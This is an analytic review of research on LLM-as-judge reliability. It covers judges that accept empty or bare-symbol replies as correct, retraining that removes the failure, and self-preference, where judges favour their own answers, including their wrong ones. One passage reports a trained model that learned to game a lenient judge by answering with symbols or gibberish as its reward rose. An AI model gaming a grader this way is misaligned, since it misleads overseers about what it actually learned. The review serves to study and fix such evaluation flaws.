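The replies were paired with questions from two general reasoning sets and three maths sets, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). The last column of the table shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a separate test in which judges check ordinary replies against references.

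| False positive rate, average of ten replies | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 94.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
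| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 95.0% |

Neither accuracy on ordinary replies nor size reliably predicts how often a judge marks empty replies correct. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were about equally accurate on VerifyBench, but across the five sets Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty replies and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. The larger Qwen judge did much worse than the smaller one on every set. Both Llama judges did badly, though the larger was slightly better on NaturalReasoning.

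The averages also combine replies with very different acceptance rates. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted one reply 0.3% of the time and another 53.6% of the time.

### The curve from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then ran the test on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. As model size increased, the false positive rate rose, fell and rose again, with a similar pattern on all five sets. They also measured each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary replies, and suggested an explanation for each stage of the pattern.

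| Size | Agreement with GPT-4o (κ) | False positive rate | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.10 | Lowest | Compares the wording literally and says NO at any obvious mismatch |
| 1.5B, 3B | 0.83, 0.81 | Much higher | Notices rough similarity but can't check details, so says YES too often |
| 7B, 14B | 0.85, 0.92 | Low | Compares precisely and remains cautious |
| 32B, 72B | 0.90, 0.89 | High again | Solves the problem itself and compares the reference with its own solution |

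The 0.5B model's low false positive rate doesn't show that it judges well. A judge that said NO to everything would have a false positive rate and a κ of zero, and the 0.5B model came fairly close to that. Of the useful judges, the 7B and 14B models were the safest.

Zhao and colleagues guessed at these explanations after seeing the curve, and they present them as a hypothesis. The second looks doubtful for some of the replies, because a bare punctuation mark is not similar in meaning to a reference answer such as "72". The fourth is more interesting, and some of their other results can test it.

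### Does the judge solve the problem instead of reading the reply?

The idea came from watching Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the question and compared the reference with its own solution. If that solution is right, it matches the reference, and the judge says YES whatever the reply contains. (The same habit would lead a judge to accept a reply that repeats its own mistake.)

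If this is what large judges do, removing the question from the prompt should stop it, since the judge then has nothing to solve.

| False positive rate with → without the question | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 9.0% → 0.2% | 51.4% → 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% → 2.3% | 62.3% → 50.1% |
| GSM8K | 12.8% → 0.7% | 87.6% → 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% → 6.1% | 78.7% → 2.8% |
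| AIME | 3.9% → 0.0% | 54.0% → 0.0% |

When the question was hidden, the 72B judge's false positives on the maths sets almost vanished, as predicted. But the 7B judge also lost most of its false positives, even though it was supposed to check answers carefully rather than solve the questions. On NaturalReasoning, the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty replies without seeing the questions, so solving them can't be the reason.

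A second prediction is that a judge should accept more empty replies on problems it can solve. Zhao and colleagues didn't frame their experiment as a test of this, but they prompted four judges to reason step by step, which lets a judge work out a solution, and took the majority of five verdicts.

| False positive rate with reasoning first | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
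| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

All four judges accepted fewer empty replies as the problems got harder, and the larger judge in each family accepted more at every level. Reasoning raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B accepted empty replies from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, where it can solve most problems, but left the rate almost unchanged on AIME, where it can solve very few. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that the base version of this model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, 64.6% on a sample of MATH and 0.3% on the 2024 AIME. This pattern is fairly strong evidence that judges that reason about maths often grade their own solution.

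This explanation fits the one-word verdicts much less well. Without reasoning, LLaMA3-8B accepted 82.0% of empty replies on AIME, and it can hardly have solved competition problems without writing any steps. With reasoning, the rate fell to 7.9%. On the Multi-subject set, reasoning raised the rate from 9.0% to 34.6% for the 7B Qwen judge but lowered it from 51.4% to 5.3% for the 72B one.

### Mistaking the reference for the reply

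An older explanation doesn't require the judge to solve anything. In another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges one-word replies unrelated to the question. Llama-2 70B marked many of them correct, although it agreed fairly well with humans on real answers. The researchers suggested that a judge with nothing sensible to evaluate may evaluate the reference answer instead and find it correct.

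This would fit the odd result on NaturalReasoning, where reference answers are often long. Unlike a bare number, a long written reference can look like a good answer even without the question. It would also explain how a judge could accept empty replies to problems far beyond its ability.

Giving the judge a question, a wrong reference answer and an empty reply could distinguish the two explanations. A judge that solves the problem would find that the reference doesn't match its solution and output NO, while one that mistakes the reference for the reply would find a perfect match and output YES.

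In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did use false references, though with real replies. They told judges to grade by the reference provided, then replaced the correct one with an unrelated answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The table shows how often three Qwen2.5 judges marked a reply correct on 1,000 factual questions.

| Reference | Reply | Verdict it should get | 7B | 32B | 72B |
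|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct | 96.5% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| True | False | Incorrect | 0.6% | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| False | True | Incorrect | 1.4% | 25.4% | 35.4% |
| False | The same false answer | Correct | 50.0% | 58.1% | 74.9% |

The third row supports the idea that large judges rely on their own knowledge. When the reference contradicted a true reply, the 72B judge still accepted the reply over a third of the time, while the 7B judge almost never did. The gap was wider on a set of science questions, where the 72B judge accepted 76.9% of such replies and the 7B judge accepted 3.8%.

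But a judge that relied more on its own knowledge should also have rejected more false replies, whereas the 72B judge accepted more of them in both the second and the fourth row. The larger judges were more lenient with every combination. Leniency alone can't explain the whole pattern, since acceptance rose by 34 points in the third row and only 11 in the second, but it probably explains some of the empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B accepted.

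### The same models with a different prompt

Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 judges on empty replies and found no increase at the largest size. They used 471 maths problems and let the judges reason first. The judges accepted bare symbols at these rates:

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 44.4% | 29.7% | – | – | 18.9% |

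The 72B judge that accepted most empty replies in one study accepted almost none in the other, possibly because the prompts differed. Huang and colleagues describe adding the question to the prompt for judges specially trained to check answers, so the general-purpose judges may have seen only the reply and the reference. If so, their 0.4% acceptance rate would agree with the near-zero rates that Zhao and colleagues found on maths without the question. Whatever the reason, these models do not always accept more empty replies at 72B than at 14B.

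The second row shows how much training matters. Qwen2.5-Math, a version of the same family with extra training in maths, accepted bare symbols far more often at every size tested. This also fits the idea that the judge is solving problems, since these models have had a lot of practice at solving problems and little at checking answers.

### Removing the failure by retraining

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judges by adding 20,000 replies, all labelled wrong, to an existing training set of 160,000 replies labelled right or wrong. To make each new reply, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to a question from the set and kept only the first sentence, which usually has no substance. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples, which included none of the ten test replies.

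The average false positive rate fell to 0.1% for the 7B judge and 0.8% for the 32B judge. The highest rates for any combination of reply and question set were 2.9% and 5.4%. Agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary replies was 0.91 and 0.89, so the new judges had not become too strict with real answers.

Most of the improvement at 7B didn't need the 20,000 extra examples. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same 7B model on the original 160,000 replies, accepted 1.1% of empty replies on average, down from 12.6% before fine-tuning. The extra examples mainly helped in the cases where the earlier judge still accepted up to 11.5%. The labels for the 160,000 replies came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts two-thirds of empty replies. Those labels still trained a smaller judge to reject nearly all of them, presumably because Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on real answers are good.

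Other training made a judge accept more empty answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5B reasoning model to check answers, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But the share of bare symbols it accepted also rose, from 23.6% to 29.5%. When they used it to train another model, that model began answering with single symbols or gibberish after about 450 steps. The reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same replies fell. But a 3B judge trained to give a verdict without reasoning accepted only 0.2% of bare symbols, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

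Training therefore seems to matter more than size, and a developer can remove the failure without changing the size of the judge. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the average rate at which judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters marked empty answers correct ranged from 0.1% to 76.9%, a wider gap than the one between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. Size may still matter in judges without such training, and the results with reasoning suggest that it does on maths, because larger models can solve more of the problems.

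### Newer judges

There is little evidence on the judges of 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, still relies on the 2025 rates for empty answers and concludes that larger judges are not reliably safer. Lee and colleagues offer indirect evidence that newer reasoning models read the reply and reference more carefully. When the references were false, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 95.7% of the time on the 1,000 factual questions, compared with 69.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Reasoning probably helped, since the reasoning version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 91.5% and the ordinary version scored 69.7%.

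This failure still occurred in training in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 250 replies that lacked a final answer to audit the judge that supplied its rewards. The judge marked 11.5% of them correct, and 15.7% when it could see more of the target answer. The difference is only about ten replies and could be chance, but we would expect an increase if the judge sometimes gives a reply credit for what the target answer contains.

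## Self-preference on questions with a known answer

A judge that solves a problem itself before grading is likely to accept any answer that repeats its mistake, including its own earlier answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates this error from justified self-preference, which is hard to do on open-ended tasks, by using questions whose answers a program can check. Stronger judges chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger judges were also more likely than weaker ones to choose them over correct answers.

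### Eleven judges against seven opponents

The judges were five Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B, four Llama 3 models from 3B to 70B, and two Gemma 2 models. Each answered 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the coding problems in MBPP+, which come with tests that show whether a program works. Each judge then compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

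The judge saw each pair in both orders and chose a winner or called a tie without reasoning first. An answer won if the judge chose it twice, or chose it once and called a tie once. If the judge chose a different answer in each order, the pair counted as a tie.

Chen and colleagues defined three measures. Call a pair decisive if exactly one of its two answers is right. Let C mean that the judge chooses its own answer, R that only its own answer is right, and W that only the other answer is right.

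- The self-preference ratio, P(C), is the share of all pairs on which the judge chooses its own answer.
- The legitimate share, P(R | C and decisive), is how often the judge's own answer is the right one when it chooses that answer in a decisive pair.
- The harmful rate, P(C | W), is how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right.

In an invented example of 100 pairs, only the judge's answer is right in 30 and only the other answer is right in 10. The judge chooses its own answer in 27 of the 30, 6 of the 10, and 15 of the remaining 60. Its self-preference ratio is 48/100, or 48%, its legitimate share is 27/33, or 82%, and its harmful rate is 6/10, or 60%. Most of its self-preference is legitimate, yet it still chooses its own answer in most of the pairs where only the other answer is right.

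### What rises with task accuracy

Judges that solved the tasks more accurately had higher self-preference ratios, with correlations of 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+. They also picked the right answer more often in decisive pairs (correlations of 0.795, 0.708 and 0.899).

| Judge | Self-preference ratio, MATH500 | Legitimate share, MATH500 | Harmful rate, MATH500 | Harmful rate, MMLU | Harmful rate, MBPP+ |
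|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7% | 84.0% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.9% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.3% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
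| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.6% | 90.5% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0% | 70.9% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen2.5 judge, had a legitimate share of about 97% on MATH500 (the paper's text gives 96.57% and its full results 97.3%). But a high legitimate share doesn't require good judgement. A judge that always chose its own answer would score 95% if that answer was the correct one in 95% of decisive pairs, and most of the seven opponents were much weaker than Qwen2.5-72B. Against GPT-4o, its legitimate share was 87.2% on MATH500, 45.0% on MMLU and 40.0% on MBPP+. This means that when it chose its own answer over GPT-4o's in decisive pairs on MMLU and MBPP+, it was wrong more often than right.

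A decline in position bias may also explain part of the rise in the self-preference ratio, because position bias can hide self-preference. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer on only 1.7% of MATH500 pairs, probably because it declared a tie or gave inconsistent verdicts on most of the others.

The harmful rate rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, though not at every step. The pattern was less regular in other families. Among the Llama judges, the rate rose steeply with size on MMLU, stayed between 29% and 40% on MATH500, and was the same for the 3B model and Llama-3.3-70B on MBPP+.

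Chen and colleagues stress that Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate on MATH500 (86%) was far above its overall self-preference ratio (55%). This comparison is misleading because the ratio includes pairs in which both answers are right, where a tie is the natural verdict. The 86% is also an unweighted average across opponents. The rate was 100% against five opponents but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves, so the 100% rates probably come from very few pairs.

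The published figures also conflict with the definitions. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B has both a harmful rate and a legitimate share of 100% against Phi-3.5. A 100% harmful rate means it chose its own wrong answer whenever only Phi-3.5 was right, and those choices must bring its legitimate share below 100%. The two measures may have treated ties differently, so it is safer to compare harmful rates between judges than to compare one judge's harmful rate with its other scores.

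### More bias per error, fewer errors

A stronger judge can have a higher harmful rate and still wrongly favour itself less often, because fewer of its own answers are wrong. If its own answer is wrong on a share e of decisive pairs and its harmful rate is H, it wrongly favours itself on a share e × H of those pairs.

A strong judge can be more biased than a weak one when it errs but still do less harm in total, because it errs less often. In an example with invented error shares, the strong judge is wrong on 20% of decisive pairs and has a harmful rate of 86%, so it misjudges about 17% of the pairs in its own favour. The weak judge is wrong on 60% and has a harmful rate of 50%, so it misjudges 30% in its own favour.

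However, this result depends on the opponent. The strong judge does less harm than the weak one only while it is wrong on fewer than 35% of decisive pairs. If it faced a better model and was wrong on half of them, it would misjudge 43% in its own favour. This matters when developers use a strong model to judge itself against other strong models.

A judge can also fail to recognise its own right answers, which lowers its score. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, subtract these cases to get the net error in the judge's favour:

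e × H − (1 − e) × (1 − G)

G is how often the judge chooses its own answer when only that answer is right. If G is 95% for the strong judge and 70% for the weak one, the net errors are about 13% and 18%. The gap between the judges is smaller than before because the weak judge more often fails to choose its own right answers.

### Separating self-preference from hard questions

A more basic problem with the harmful rate is that it counts only questions the judge answered wrongly, and a strong model's errors fall mostly on hard questions. A judge that can't solve a question may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. It might then guess, or repeat the mistaken reasoning that led to its own answer. Either could give it a high harmful rate without any special preference for its own work.

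Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer stayed the same. Let s(x, a, b) be the probability that the judge votes for answer a over answer b on question x, averaged over both orders. The remaining self-preference is the average of

s(x, own wrong answer, right answer) − s(x, other model's wrong answer, right answer)

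Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 52% of the time. Its harmful rate is 60%, but only 8 percentage points of that depend on the answer being its own.

They applied this baseline to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues'. Only 51% of the earlier cases remained statistically significant, and on average the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The table shows the results for the three tasks with checkable answers.

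| Own wrong answer chosen → percentage points left after the baseline | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% → −1.5 | 53.9% → 2.8 | 50.1% → −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 9.4 | 52.8% → 10.3 | 45.0% → 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% → −2.8 | 60.0% → 12.9 | 25.8% → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% → 12.4 | 67.6% → 17.1 | 15.3% → 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% → 20.0 | 62.0% → 19.3 | 25.8% → 10.3 |
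| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% → −5.1 | 18.7% → −12.6 | 28.0% → −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% → −4.7 | 35.5% → 0.3 | 29.6% → 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3% → −2.1 | 46.8% → 7.3 | 37.8% → 6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% → −3.8 | 65.4% → 23.3 | 38.7% → 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% → −1.6 | 33.9% → −5.9 | 22.9% → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% → 1.4 | 43.2% → 0.9 | 41.0% → 8.4 |

The baseline removed most of the self-preference, but the rest was still linked to judge size, and in the Qwen2.5 family the link became clearer. From 3B to 72B, the harmful rate rose only slightly on MATH500 and MMLU and fell on MBPP+, while the remaining self-preference rose on all three. The Llama judges showed a similar rise on MMLU and MBPP+, but on MATH500 all four slightly preferred other models' wrong answers to their own.

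For Qwen2.5-72B, the baseline explained only 60% to 69% of the measured self-preference, compared with the overall average of 89.6%. The average is higher partly because a judge that prefers other models' wrong answers counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* concludes that most reported self-preference may come from such measurement problems, but this is less true of the strongest judges than of the weakest.

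These results also let us test whether total harm falls as judges improve. The table multiplies the number of MMLU cases each Qwen2.5 judge got wrong by the two rates.

| Judge | Cases with a wrong own answer | Expected votes for it | Votes left after the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 93 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 59 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 42 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 45 | 11 |
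| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 31 | 10 |

The expected number of votes for wrong answers fell by two-thirds from the smallest judge to the largest. But from 7B upwards, around 10 of those votes depended on the answer being the judge's own, whatever the judge's size, because the bias per error grew about as fast as errors became rarer. On this task, larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but self-preference caused a larger share of them.

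### Is another model's wrong answer a fair comparison?

Two wrong answers to the same question can differ in how convincing they are. A 72B model may make a subtle slip in an otherwise sound solution, while a 3B model's answer may be obviously confused. Few models are as strong as the strongest judge, so its replacement answers mostly come from weaker models and may be less convincing. The baseline could therefore overstate the strongest judge's self-preference in particular.

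Roytburg and colleagues checked this in two ways. One check used only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in task accuracy. The table gives the remaining self-preference in percentage points, averaged over the three tasks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All other models | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
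|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.7 (1.4) | −3.5 (2.3) | −0.6 (1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 (1.9) | −0.1 (2.5) | 2.7 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

Four of the five averages for all other models are lower than the paper's main results imply, and one is higher. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but comparisons within the table are still useful. When the replacement had the same wrong final answer, three large judges still preferred their own version. Treating the wrong answer as correct therefore can't fully explain this preference, though the judges may have found their own reasoning more convincing.

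With the two closest models, only Qwen2.5-72B still had a remainder about twice its standard error. The estimates for the Qwen2.5 judges in the table still rise with size, but they are uncertain enough that chance could explain much of the trend. The evidence that larger judges favour their own errors more is therefore only suggestive.

Shared mistakes can produce strong self-preference even in small models. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small vision-language models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily judges accepted each model's errors. When the models solved the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they repeated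 it or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. A judge that makes the same mistake twice will often accept its own answer, whether or not it recognises the text as its own.

### Newer judges on failing code

The judges in these experiments on maths, knowledge and code date from 2024. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer judges on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Twelve models wrote programs, then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. The correct verdicts came from running the programs. The judges saw one program at a time, so they could not compare it with a better one.

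The main measure divides the share of a judge's own failures that it marked as passes by the same share for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows seven of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Accuracy as a judge | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 15.8 |
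| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. But a ratio can rise because a judge gets better at catching other models' errors. GPT-oss-120B had a much higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick but a slightly smaller difference. Measured by the difference, self-preference didn't rise steadily with accuracy, although GPT-5 still stood out.

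A stronger judge can make far fewer mistakes and still give itself a larger unfair advantage in a ranking. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own failures, while Gemma 3 12B wrongly passed 1,172 of its own. But Gemma was just as lenient with other models, whereas GPT-5 was more lenient with itself, which added about two percentage points to its pass rate.

Hard questions explain part of GPT-5's result. Stronger models' failures were harder for the twelve judges to detect, so Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell from 20 to 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. Each comparison used only 209 to 247 tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but all three are clearly above 1. GPT-5's bugs may still have been harder to spot, because two programs can fail the same test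 with different bugs.

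## Self-preference between answers of equal quality

Developers use judges for questions with checkable answers, but also to compare explanations, advice and creative writing, where often no answer is simply wrong. Researchers have tried to control for quality in these comparisons by matching answers with similar scores, subtracting the verdicts of other judges, or having several judges rank the same answer. One study found that larger judges favour themselves less, but another claims that stronger judges often favour themselves more. Much of this conflict probably comes from how each measure treats a judge that can't tell two answers apart.

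### Twenty judges on matched pairs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters answer 100 open-ended prompts. This is a different team from the one that tested the Qwen3 and MiniMax judges. Two judges outside the 20, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

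Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against matched answers from the others, in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of these pairs on which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ is the same share for matched pairs of other models' answers, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. A judge that chose its own answer both times on 50% of pairs, and the target both times on 40%, would have a self-preference of +0.10.

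| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | +0.181 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 |
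| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan, had the highest self-preference of the 20 judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest. Eight judges clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference.

Yang and colleagues write that stronger models often have more self-preference, but they acknowledge that their plot of self-preference against answer quality shows no clear linear relation. They also tested how often each judge picked the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, which is another measure of capability. Across the 20 judges, the correlation between this accuracy and self-preference is only 0.17, calculated from the published figures. It rises to 0.34 when counting only the size of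 the bias, not its direction. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which would require about 0.44 with 20 judges.

The model families don't share a trend either. Self-preference was slightly lower in the larger Gemma model and rose sharply between two DeepSeek releases of the same size. It became more negative with size in the three Llama models, although those also come from different releases.

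### What the baseline leaves in

Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. Their definition doesn't achieve this. It includes every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two entries counts as a success. If the judge flips, neither does. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs with a stable verdict, whatever the judge's tastes are. (They used fewer than ten such pairs per question, but a sample with randomly chosen targets would give the same result on average.)

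Suppose a judge prefers long answers, usually writes them, and can't recognize its own answers. It never flips, and it chooses its own answer on 70% of pairs because that answer is longer. Its baseline is 0.5, so its measured self-preference is +0.20, even though any other judge with the same preference for length would have made the same choices.

Judges can share such tastes to a large degree. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a later version of the experiment, in which five models each wrote descriptions and chose between them. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Across products, paper abstracts and film summaries, models chose their own text over human text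 only 1.9 percentage points more often than they chose other models' text. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true difference could be zero. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question.

LongCat's +0.307 could therefore partly reflect a style that other judges like too. Showing other judges the same pairs would test this, because they would choose LongCat's answers about as often as LongCat does if they shared its taste.

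The matching is also imprecise. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit for a match. Errors this large favour strong models. A strong model usually writes better answers, so when its answer gets the same score as a weak model's, the scorers are more likely to have underrated the strong model's answer or overrated the weak model's than the reverse. A fair judge would then choose the strong model's answer more than half the time, which would look like positive self-preference in a strong judge and negative self-preference in a weak one.

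Yang and colleagues checked their matches against the judgement of three experts, who sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The scores matched the experts' judgement on whether two answers were equal for 79.8% of pairs, a good result given that the test favoured close cases. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour the stronger models. Counting answers as equal only when their scores were identical changed the results little (+0.336 for LongCat and −0.214 for Claude Sonnet 4.5), and it wouldn't remove errors in the scores themselves.

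### How position bias hides self-preference

Requiring the same choice in both orders protects against mistaking position bias for self-preference. It also lowers the measured self-preference of judges that often choose by position. A simple model, which is not from Yang and colleagues, shows by how much.

Suppose a judge follows position on a share s of all pairs. On the rest, it chooses its own answer with probability q when that answer is in the pair. It then chooses its own answer in both orders on (1 − s)q of the pairs. The baseline is half the stable pairs, or (1 − s)/2. The measured self-preference is therefore

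(1 − s)q − (1 − s)/2 = (1 − s)(q − ½)

With q = 0.7, this is 0.02 when s = 0.9 and 0.18 when s = 0.1. Both judges favour their own answers equally when they ignore the order, but the second appears nine times as biased. If stronger judges follow position less often, measured self-preference may rise with capability even if the underlying preference stays the same.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Doubling the baseline gives the share of stable verdicts, 1 − s, and dividing ρ by that share gives q.

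| Judge | Stable verdicts (1 − s) | Own answer chosen, among stable verdicts (q) | Measured self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 85% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 74% | 53% | +0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 83% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 72% | +0.181 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 68% | +0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | – | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 13% | −0.060 |
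| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 22% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 23% | −0.229 |

Llama 3.2 3B's self-preference score was near zero (−0.001) because it almost never chose the same answer again when the order of the answers was swapped, so the score is not evidence of fairness. The 8B and 70B Llama models both rejected their own answers in most of their stable verdicts, meaning those that held in both orders. The 70B model's measured bias was larger because it had more than three times as many stable verdicts as the 8B model.

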